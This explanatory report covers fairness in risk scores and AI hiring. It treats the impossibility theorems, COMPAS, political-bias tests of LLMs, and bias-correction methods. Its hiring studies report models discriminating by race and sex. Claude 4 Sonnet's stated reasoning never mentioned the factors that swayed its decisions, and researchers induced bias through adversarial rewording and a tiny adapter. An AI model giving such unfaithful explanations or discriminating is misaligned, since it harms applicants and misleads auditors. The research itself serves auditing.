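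Equal error rates would require the score to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. It misses 30% of reoffenders in each group, so the false negative rates are equal. But it wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in group A who did not reoffend (30%) and 90 of the 700 in group B (13%), so the false positive rates differ.

Equal predictive value requires a flag to be right equally often in both groups. The score meets this measure because 70% of the people it flags in each group went on to reoffend. The company that sells the score can therefore use accurate figures to call it fair, and a defendant in group A who did not reoffend can use accurate figures to call it unfair.

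### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects these quantities in one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the equation, p is the base rate, the share of the group who are true cases (here, people who reoffend). FPR (false positive rate) is the share of everyone else whom the system wrongly flags, FNR (false negative rate) is the share of true cases it misses, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people whom it flags correctly. The system correctly flags p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so it wrongly flags p(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV) / PPV of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who are not true cases, gives the FPR.

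In the example, PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, so only the base rates differ:

Group A: 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.7 = 30%

Group B: 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 13%

A developer can lower group A's false positive rate to 13%, but only by making another measure worse. If a flag must still be right 70% of the time, the score would fail to flag 70% of the reoffenders in group A. The developer could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%. A flag would then be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people from the two groups differently.

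Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. Their first condition is calibration within groups. For example, 40% of the people in each group who get a score of 40% must turn out to be true cases. The second condition is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

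A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average across a group equals the group's base rate. Let x be the average score of true cases and y the average score of everyone else:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and the same y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. The calculation does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so the result also applies to human experts who estimate risk.

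### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers discuss a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the figures for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

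| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value of a higher-risk rating | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, and other critics showed that the score was well calibrated. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe refused to share its calculations, which it called proprietary. This made it hard for defendants to challenge their scores but did not affect this dispute, because anyone with the scores and arrest records could work out all the figures.

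Chouldechova's equation explains most of the gap in false positives. If the predictive value and false negative rate of COMPAS had been the same for black defendants as for white ones, the false positive rate for black defendants would still have been 38%. Northpointe could not have closed the gap while keeping those two figures equal for both groups.

The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone rated high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the two groups is:

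(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If penalties ranged from zero to 12 months, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a wrong high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

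### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no system can meet all the measures at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but better information can still reduce harm. If it raised the predictive value in the court example to 90% and cut the false negative rate to 10%, the false positive rates would fall to 10% in group A and about 4% in group B. The measures would still conflict, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged in both groups, and the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 17 percentage points to 6.

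A developer may also accept near-equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value in which each measure differs by at most 5 points between groups, when the base rates were less than 20 points apart. This is compatible with the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a score can nearly meet their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but they did not explore how much room this leaves in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on such work to argue that developers can use several measures together even if the measures are inconsistent in theory.

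Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, including Taiwanese loans and Ukrainian school exams. For each task, a program searched for a list of people to select that kept all three measures close enough across groups. It succeeded for at least some list lengths in 14 of the 16 comparisons in the paper's main results. In one of the two failures, the base rates differed by only 6.4 points, so a small difference does not guarantee a solution.

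However, the program used everyone's actual outcome to choose the lists. Its success proves that a nearly fair selection exists, but a deployed model has to find one before anyone knows who will default or fail an exam. The task is also harder when a developer compares smaller groups, such as black women and white men, because their base rates usually differ more.

A tolerance of 5 points can also hide a large difference when the rates are low. Suppose the court's score flags only 240 people in group A, of whom 200 reoffend, and 156 in group B, of whom 135 reoffend. The false positive rates are 8% and 3%, the false negative rates 60% and 55%, and the predictive values 83% and 87%. Every gap is within 5 points, but people in group A who do not reoffend are more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The score also misses most reoffenders in both groups.

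When a developer has to put one measure first, the best guide is the harm each kind of mistake does to people. If a flag can keep someone in jail, the false positive rate matters most, because the people wrongly flagged bear the harm. If a flag brings help, the greater harm is to those the system misses. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing might want equal false negative rates, so that the system does not overlook struggling pupils in one group more often than in another.

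Equal selection rates suit some hiring and university admissions decisions, where the law may require them. Chouldechova considers them hard to justify for predicting crime. The right measure therefore depends on the use as well as the model. For example, a score that a court accepts for assigning support may be unacceptable for setting bail. Bell and colleagues recommend that developers discuss the choice with the people the system will affect.

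### When the recorded base rates are wrong

All these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as correct. For COMPAS, the recorded outcome was a new arrest, an imperfect measure of a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so the data miss many people who reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

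Suppose that half of each of two groups reoffends, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 25%. A score that flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in both groups meets all three measures, and 70% of the people it flags in each group actually reoffend.

An auditor who relies on arrests would reach a different conclusion. If police are equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders, the auditor would find new arrests for 56% of flagged people in the first group and only 35% in the second. The score would appear to exaggerate the second group's risk. A developer who adjusted the score to remove this apparent bias would lower scores for the group whose offenders are better at avoiding arrest, or whose neighbourhoods have fewer police.

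An equal result on a fairness measure is therefore only as reliable as the outcome data. A lender with accurate records of missed payments has the same problem if it charged one group higher interest, which made that group's loans harder to repay. More data of the same kind would not help. The auditor needs a better measure of the outcome, or at least an estimate of how wrong the records could be before the conclusion would change.

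### How Facebook's policy team used fairness

A company can also choose a measure because it protects the company. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes Fairness Flow, a tool that Facebook's Responsible AI team developed to compare a model's accuracy across groups of users. The tool offered engineers four definitions of fairness. According to its documentation on applying them to misinformation detection, a fair model should flag more posts by conservatives if they post a larger share of the misinformation, and the same goes for liberals.

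According to a former researcher, members of the company's policy team took the opposite view, that such models should not affect conservatives more than liberals. They once blocked a medical misinformation detector that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and said it could not go live until it affected both groups equally. The researcher told Hao that the model would have had no effect on misinformation after this change.

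The policy team's rule resembles equal selection rates, a measure that even a perfect detector can fail. Suppose users on one side post 600 false items in every 10,000 and users on the other side post 200. A perfect detector would flag 600 posts from the first side and 200 from the second. To flag the same number on both sides, it would have to leave 400 false posts unflagged or flag 400 true ones.

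The story of the blocked detector comes from one unnamed former employee. A spokesperson for the policy team denied that similar cases in the press formed a pattern, and declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. Many of the incidents also happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. The policy team could have argued that the base rates were in dispute, since somebody has to decide which posts are false. That objection is reasonable for some political claims but weak for medical claims that researchers have tested thoroughly.

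Facebook's rules did little to prevent this, because fairness testing was largely optional and the company did not enforce its guidance on which definition of fairness to use. A buyer or regulator should therefore ask who chose a system's fairness measure, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the results.

### Why open-ended text has no agreed measure

The same measures work for a language model that makes decisions, such as sorting job applications, because an auditor can count whom it selects. They do not work for a model that writes an essay about immigration, because there are no decisions to count and no later event proves the essay right or wrong. Bias may lie in the essay's tone or in what it leaves out. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

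One way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a political questionnaire. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic scale and a social one. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average. But the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the results, so a single score may depend as much on how the test was given as on the model's leaning.

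*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares a model's votes on parliamentary motions with those of real parties. This ties the result to actual politics, but a model that votes like a centrist party is neutral only if one accepts that party's position as neutral.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) avoids defining a political centre by measuring how differently models analyse pairs of legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two models, both from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises made the two Qwen models look much more even-handed, so the result depends heavily on whether a one-sided refusal counts as bias.

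### How developers define political even-handedness

Anthropic measures even-handedness by comparing a model's answers to opposing requests. Its test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In one pair, the first prompt asks for an argument for a Democratic health policy and the second asks for an argument for a Republican one. Another model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The test separately measures how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, the two Anthropic models tested 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

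OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach and scores each answer against a standard of objectivity. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
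- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate ones
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The two definitions can give different results. A chatbot that echoed the anger of liberal and conservative users equally could do well on Anthropic's comparison but would lose points on OpenAI's for amplifying both. Averages under OpenAI's method can also hide a difference between the two sides, so the company reports results by the prompt's political slant too. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

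OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. Even the reference answers its staff wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so zero is not a realistic target. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's live responses, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 10% of the political responses.

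Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between models suggests that the grading is consistent, but two models could make the same errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

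Under both definitions, someone still has to decide which disputes deserve balance, much as someone at Facebook had to decide which posts were false. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage where there are several legitimate viewpoints. Decisions about which disputes qualify can come under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

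Developers continue to publish such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a question-answering benchmark for bias under separate headings. A company that builds a service on one of these models cannot assume that the published scores apply to that service. Anthropic ran its 2025 test with the standing instructions used on Claude's own website, and found that such instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. API customers can write their own instructions and do not have to follow Anthropic's standards of neutrality. The test's prompts and grading instructions are public, so these customers can repeat it on their own systems.

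## Reducing bias in classifiers and language models

A developer who has chosen a fairness measure can try to meet it by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's decisions. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, sorts methods into these three types. For language models, developers also rewrite the instructions or edit the model's internal activity. Most tests of these methods use public datasets or invented applicants.

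### Three places to correct a classifier

Deleting the protected attribute, such as sex or race, from the data usually fails to remove bias because other columns carry the same information. In a dataset from the 1994 US census, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so a model trained on it tends to favour men. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which ignoring the protected attribute left models about as unfair as before.

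Reweighting leaves the records unchanged but makes some count more than others during training. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its 1,000 past applicants. It hired 300 of the 600 men and 100 of the 400 women. If it had hired both sexes at the overall rate of 40%, it would have hired 240 men and 160 women. Each record's weight is the number of applicants of that sex and outcome expected at the equal rate, divided by the actual number, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.8 and each hired woman 1.6.

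| | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Men rejected | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Women hired | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Women rejected | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |

In the weighted data, sex alone no longer predicts who gets hired. The company has to know the sex of past applicants but not of new ones. The method makes sense if the original hiring gap came from biased decisions. If the outcome were loan repayment and one group really had repaid less often, the model would learn a false repayment rate from the weighted data.

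A fairness penalty changes what the training algorithm tries to minimise:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, the weight on the gap in selection rates. For example, one version of a model might have an error rate of 10% and a 20-point gap, and another an error rate of 12% and a 5-point gap. If λ is 0.1, the totals (error rate plus λ times the gap) are 0.12 and 0.125, so training favors the first version. If λ is 0.2, they are 0.14 and 0.13, so it favors the second. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first is penalized when the second is correct. These methods need the protected attribute during training, and a company that buys a finished model cannot use them.

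That company can still set different thresholds. Suppose a hiring model passes everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100, which lets through 80% of qualified men but 60% of qualified women. Lowering the women's threshold to 50 might let through 80% of qualified women too. But it might also raise the share of unqualified women who pass from 15% to 30%. If 20% of unqualified men pass, the gap in that error rate would grow from 5 percentage points to 10. A related method evens out both error rates by changing some decisions at random, with probabilities calculated for each group, so two women with identical applications could get different answers.

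Separate thresholds are also the hardest correction to use legally, because the operator has to know each applicant's group and act on it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on race and health. A lender may therefore have a duty not to discriminate by race without having the data to check whether it does. Reweighting and penalties are easier to defend because they need not treat new applicants differently by group, but they can still be unlawful.

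Some researchers try to reduce bias without using group labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tests a method that uses people's written profiles instead, in models that predict whether a post on a question-and-answer site is helpful. Removing more information generally narrowed the gaps between groups, but removing a moderate amount often preserved more accuracy. An auditor would still need some group labels to confirm that the gaps had narrowed.

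### How often the corrections work

Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods, counting different settings of the same method separately. They tested the methods on seven types of model and eight tasks from five public datasets, including COMPAS. They repeated each combination 50 times, randomly splitting the data into training and test sets each time.

Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, averaged over four measures. The share was 59% for equal selection rates but only 24% for equal overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases. With 50 repetitions, even a small drop can be statistically significant, so this figure doesn't measure how large the drops were.

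A fairness score can also improve without the model getting better, since a model that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups equally. The team therefore compared each method with a simple baseline that replaces a random share of the model's answers with the most common answer in the data. Reweighting did best, either beating this baseline or improving both fairness and performance in 77% of runs. The worst method did so in only 13%. Across all methods, both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of runs.

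These failures occur partly because many methods target a single measure of fairness. A method designed to equalise error rates worsened both accuracy and fairness in 17% of runs when the team measured fairness by error rates, and in 32% when they measured it by selection rates.

No method was best in every scenario. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then balances accuracy against fairness during training, had the best trade-off in only 30% of scenarios, though this was more often than any other method. The method that improved fairness most often also damaged performance most often. A developer therefore has to try several methods on its own data, because a good published result on another dataset is weak evidence that a method will work.

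*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, examined which groups gain and which lose. It tested eight methods, half of them new to the comparison, on the same five datasets. Depending on the method, selection rates rose by a large amount for the disadvantaged group in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and fell by a large amount for the advantaged group in 31.3% to 62.5%. Results were worse in earlier studies of image and text models, where the methods narrowed the gap by hurting the advantaged group without helping the disadvantaged one, which critics call levelling down.

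The team then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. This helped that group without hurting the other, and selected only about one more person per hundred than applying the method to everyone. This approach would not work for an employer with ten vacancies, because each extra offer to one person means one fewer for someone else. It also brings back the legal problem, because the system must treat people differently by group.

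These comparisons provide little evidence about how the corrections perform when the population changes. The 2022 study used training and test records from the same datasets, and the team could not test deployed systems because the owners of such systems rarely release the code or data. In the threshold example, suppose a new training course later raises women's scores. A threshold of 50 would then pass more than 80% of qualified women, and the correction would disadvantage men. An operator has to measure the gap again whenever the mix of applicants changes.

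### Balancing text and training on preferences

Replacing a classifier with a language model does not avoid these problems. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that, on tabular data, traditional corrections consistently beat methods for language models, which mostly adjust the instructions and examples given to the model. Language models are more useful for text such as résumés, where the bias can come from anything in their training data.

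One remedy is to balance the training text, for example by adding a sentence about a female engineer for each one about a male engineer. Developers usually need another language model to write so many examples, and *Fairness Pruning* (2026) points out that this model has biases of its own. Filtering can also unbalance the data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

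Later, in preference training, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model is biased, the language model learns the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that reward models often score mainstream English higher than African American English.

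In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) measured how this later training affects hiring decisions. They gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's qualifications, sex, race and any disability. The fully trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models that differed only in the later training, it made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates.

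Before the later training, the models discriminated less because they barely responded to the application, including the applicant's qualifications, so they were not fairer in a useful sense. The later training made their decisions depend much more on both qualifications and group.

The disability penalty may come from gaps in the training data. In the safety data for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data, examples that argue for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% rarer than similar examples for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This shortage is consistent with the penalty but does not prove that it caused the penalty. A developer could test this by adding more of these examples and retraining the model.

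### Bias that remains under neutral answers

Researchers noticed early that a correction could hide a bias instead of removing it. Before today's language models, many systems represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, with related words close together. Debiasing methods adjusted the vectors so that a word like "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that two such methods substantially lowered the standard bias score but left gender associations that could be recovered from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" could still be close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

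In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues reported a similar problem in chatbots. They adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which a model reads a message in either African American English or standard American English and describes the writer. The descriptions were comparatively positive when a prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but much more negative when only the dialect suggested the writer's race. *Dialect vs Demographics* notes that the gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training had improved what these models wrote about race but had not removed the prejudice from their judgements.

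Newer models still show this prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated and less hireable, although the difference in hireability was statistically significant in only 14. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares two versions of a message instead of rating each alone. A recruiter who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than a test of separate ratings would suggest.

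### Hiring prompts that stopped working

The simplest way to reduce bias in a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still works under conditions closer to real hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real IT résumés, changed only the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

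In the simple version, which earlier studies had used, the instructions against bias kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then kept the same instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the open model Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

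The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Meta's description contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing them made little difference to the gaps. The researchers also could not predict when a gap would appear. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but also asking them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

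The models' reasoning did not reveal that race or sex had affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who keeps these explanations as evidence of fair treatment would have plausible reasons on file that do not show the bias.

Several other tests found that instructions do not reliably reduce bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese résumés and found that five models favoured women, even when instructed to disregard name and gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested asking models for reasons and adding a statement in support of diversity. Neither consistently reduced bias, and asking for reasons made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

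In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) ran the same 65 scenarios, such as loan applications and promotions, with and without the person's race and sex. This is a better way to judge debiasing instructions because it shows what each model would have decided without the information. Telling the models to ignore race and sex partly reduced the average differences between groups, but it moved individual decisions further from those made without the information. GPT-4.1's answers already differed from those decisions by 3.85 units on the researchers' scale, and asking it to imagine not knowing the person's race and sex increased the difference to 9.24.

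A more reliable solution is to keep the information from the model. Christian and Mazor let each model send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of itself, which could not be influenced by facts it never received. When told to ignore race and sex, however, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and some redacted versions still contained "he" or "she". An operator can avoid both failures by having ordinary software remove these details before the model sees the case.

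Redaction fails when other details reveal a candidate's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés designed for Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and sex from hobbies and activities, and they systematically favoured men with Chinese or Caucasian markers over women with Malay or Indian ones. A recruiter could delete hobbies without losing much, but languages may be a genuine qualification.

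### Editing a model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove the distinction inside the model. They averaged the lists of numbers that make up its internal activity over prompts about Black people and over prompts about white people, and took the difference as the model's direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves its activity to a neutral point on each direction:

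v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activity, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If résumés with women's names average 6 along the gender direction and those with men's names average 2, the edit sets every résumé's value along that direction to 4 and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged.

The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in all the realistic tests, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, even though the directions came from a separate, invented dataset. General ability dropped slightly in three of the four models, whose scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The fourth model, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7 points.

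This clearly improved on the prompts, but it needs white-box access, so the researchers could test it only on the four open models. A company that uses a commercial model through an API would have to rely on the developer to apply it. The study also covered only two races and two sexes, and the prompts typically had no detailed job description.

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, an earlier study of two small models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. They located the part of each model's activity that represented an applicant's race and replaced it with the average over all races. In the smaller model, Gemma, this reduced bias by 57% in university admissions and 37% in hiring. Deleting that part instead made Gemma reject every job applicant.

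The averaging also failed when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The share of applicants admitted dropped from about 41% to 4%, but an audit that reported only the bias score would have missed this because the score improved from 9.5 to 3.1.

It is unclear why the two studies differ. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, edited every layer instead of one, and looked for the directions in more varied prompts, any of which could have helped. Later work gives reasons for caution about this type of edit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that pushing a model's activity in a chosen direction can help on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed selected internal features from a 9-billion-parameter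 model. This reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions, but one way of choosing the features increased bias in tasks about education.

### Overcorrection

A correction for bias can also go too far. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini image generator for historical pictures got racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Showing a range was reasonable for a request such as "a doctor", but the system did so regardless of context.

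Overcorrection is harder to notice in hiring because no single decision looks absurd. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans, and asked whether to call each candidate back. They ran a similar test for sex on 13 of the models. The table shows the difference in callback rates for four of the models, in percentage points.

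| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white candidates or men. The later models either favoured the other group or showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues think changes in later training explain the reversal, which fits the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Some employers might defend a preference for an underrepresented group, but an employer who installs one of these models has not chosen that preference and may not know about it.

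The result for GPT-5.4-mini suggests that developers can make a model neutral, at least on one test. But Gao and colleagues used the same instructions throughout, and Karvonen and Marks showed how much a gap can depend on the rest of the prompt. A company should therefore repeat the test with its own job descriptions and instructions.

Instructions can cause overcorrection too. In a scholarship scenario, Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants in all four racial groups. When they asked it to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's sex and race, it favoured female applicants by a wider margin.

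### Telling a removed bias from a hidden one

A model that shows no bias in tests that vary only names may still show it when other details suggest an applicant's demographic group. An auditor can take two identical applications, vary the college, hobbies or dialect as well as the name, and repeat the comparison with different company details and selection rates. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents software that automates part of this work. It generates paired inputs, for example by changing "he/him" to "she/her" on a résumé, and checks for differences in decisions that the model's explanation does not mention.

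An auditor with white-box access can also look for associations that have no visible effect. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or white Americans. The main model, Gemma-3 12B, approved both groups equally often, but the difference in its internal activity between the two groups grew from layer to layer. Amplifying that difference and putting it back into the middle layers reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests.

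This does not mean that ordinary applicants were at risk, because the researchers multiplied the difference by 5 to 40, far beyond what a name normally produces. A model may also have harmless reasons to represent what a name suggests about a person. Two other results are more worrying for an operator. A second language model reworded the prompt, without asking for biased outcomes, until the first discriminated against applicants with Black names. Training an adapter with fewer than 6,000 weights, attached to a single layer, also produced consistent bias. A company that rewrites the prompt or fine-tunes a model should therefore test for bias again, even if the original passed.

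*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found hidden differences in how models represent a user's expertise. A user's race and gender affected this internal estimate but hardly changed the complexity of the models' answers, while income affected both. The estimate can influence decisions. Artificially raising it moved one small model's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and lowering it moved the rate to 25%. An internal difference alone does not show that anyone has received a worse answer, so it is best treated as a warning about what to test next.

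Auditors should compare an edit to a model's internals with an irrelevant edit of the same size. *CogBias* (2026) made this comparison for reasoning errors, not for bias between groups. Edits aimed at the type of error being measured lowered the bias score by 0.14 on average, and edits aimed at other types lowered it by 0.13. The score fell because almost any disturbance lowered it. In Nguyen and Tan's main tests, random edits also brought the bias score to zero, by making the model reject everyone. Even an edit that erases a group's direction may leave the group identifiable from other relevant information, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

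All these tests need enough cases to detect a small bias. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, and preferred the white name in 953 of those. An auditor who tried 200 pairs would expect about 12 differences, split roughly eight to four. An unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time, so a small audit could easily pass a model with a gap of 2 percentage points in how often it preferred each name.

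## Testing bias fixes on live decisions

Few organisations have measured a bias correction on real decisions and published the result. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has examined welfare-fraud algorithms in five European countries. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of decisions to audit a working public employment service, describes independent evaluations of deployed public systems as comparatively rare. Research on Germany's employment service, for instance, used official records but examined undeployed models. The best-documented exception is a welfare system in Amsterdam, which passed its bias test and then failed in use.

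### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Until then, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center.

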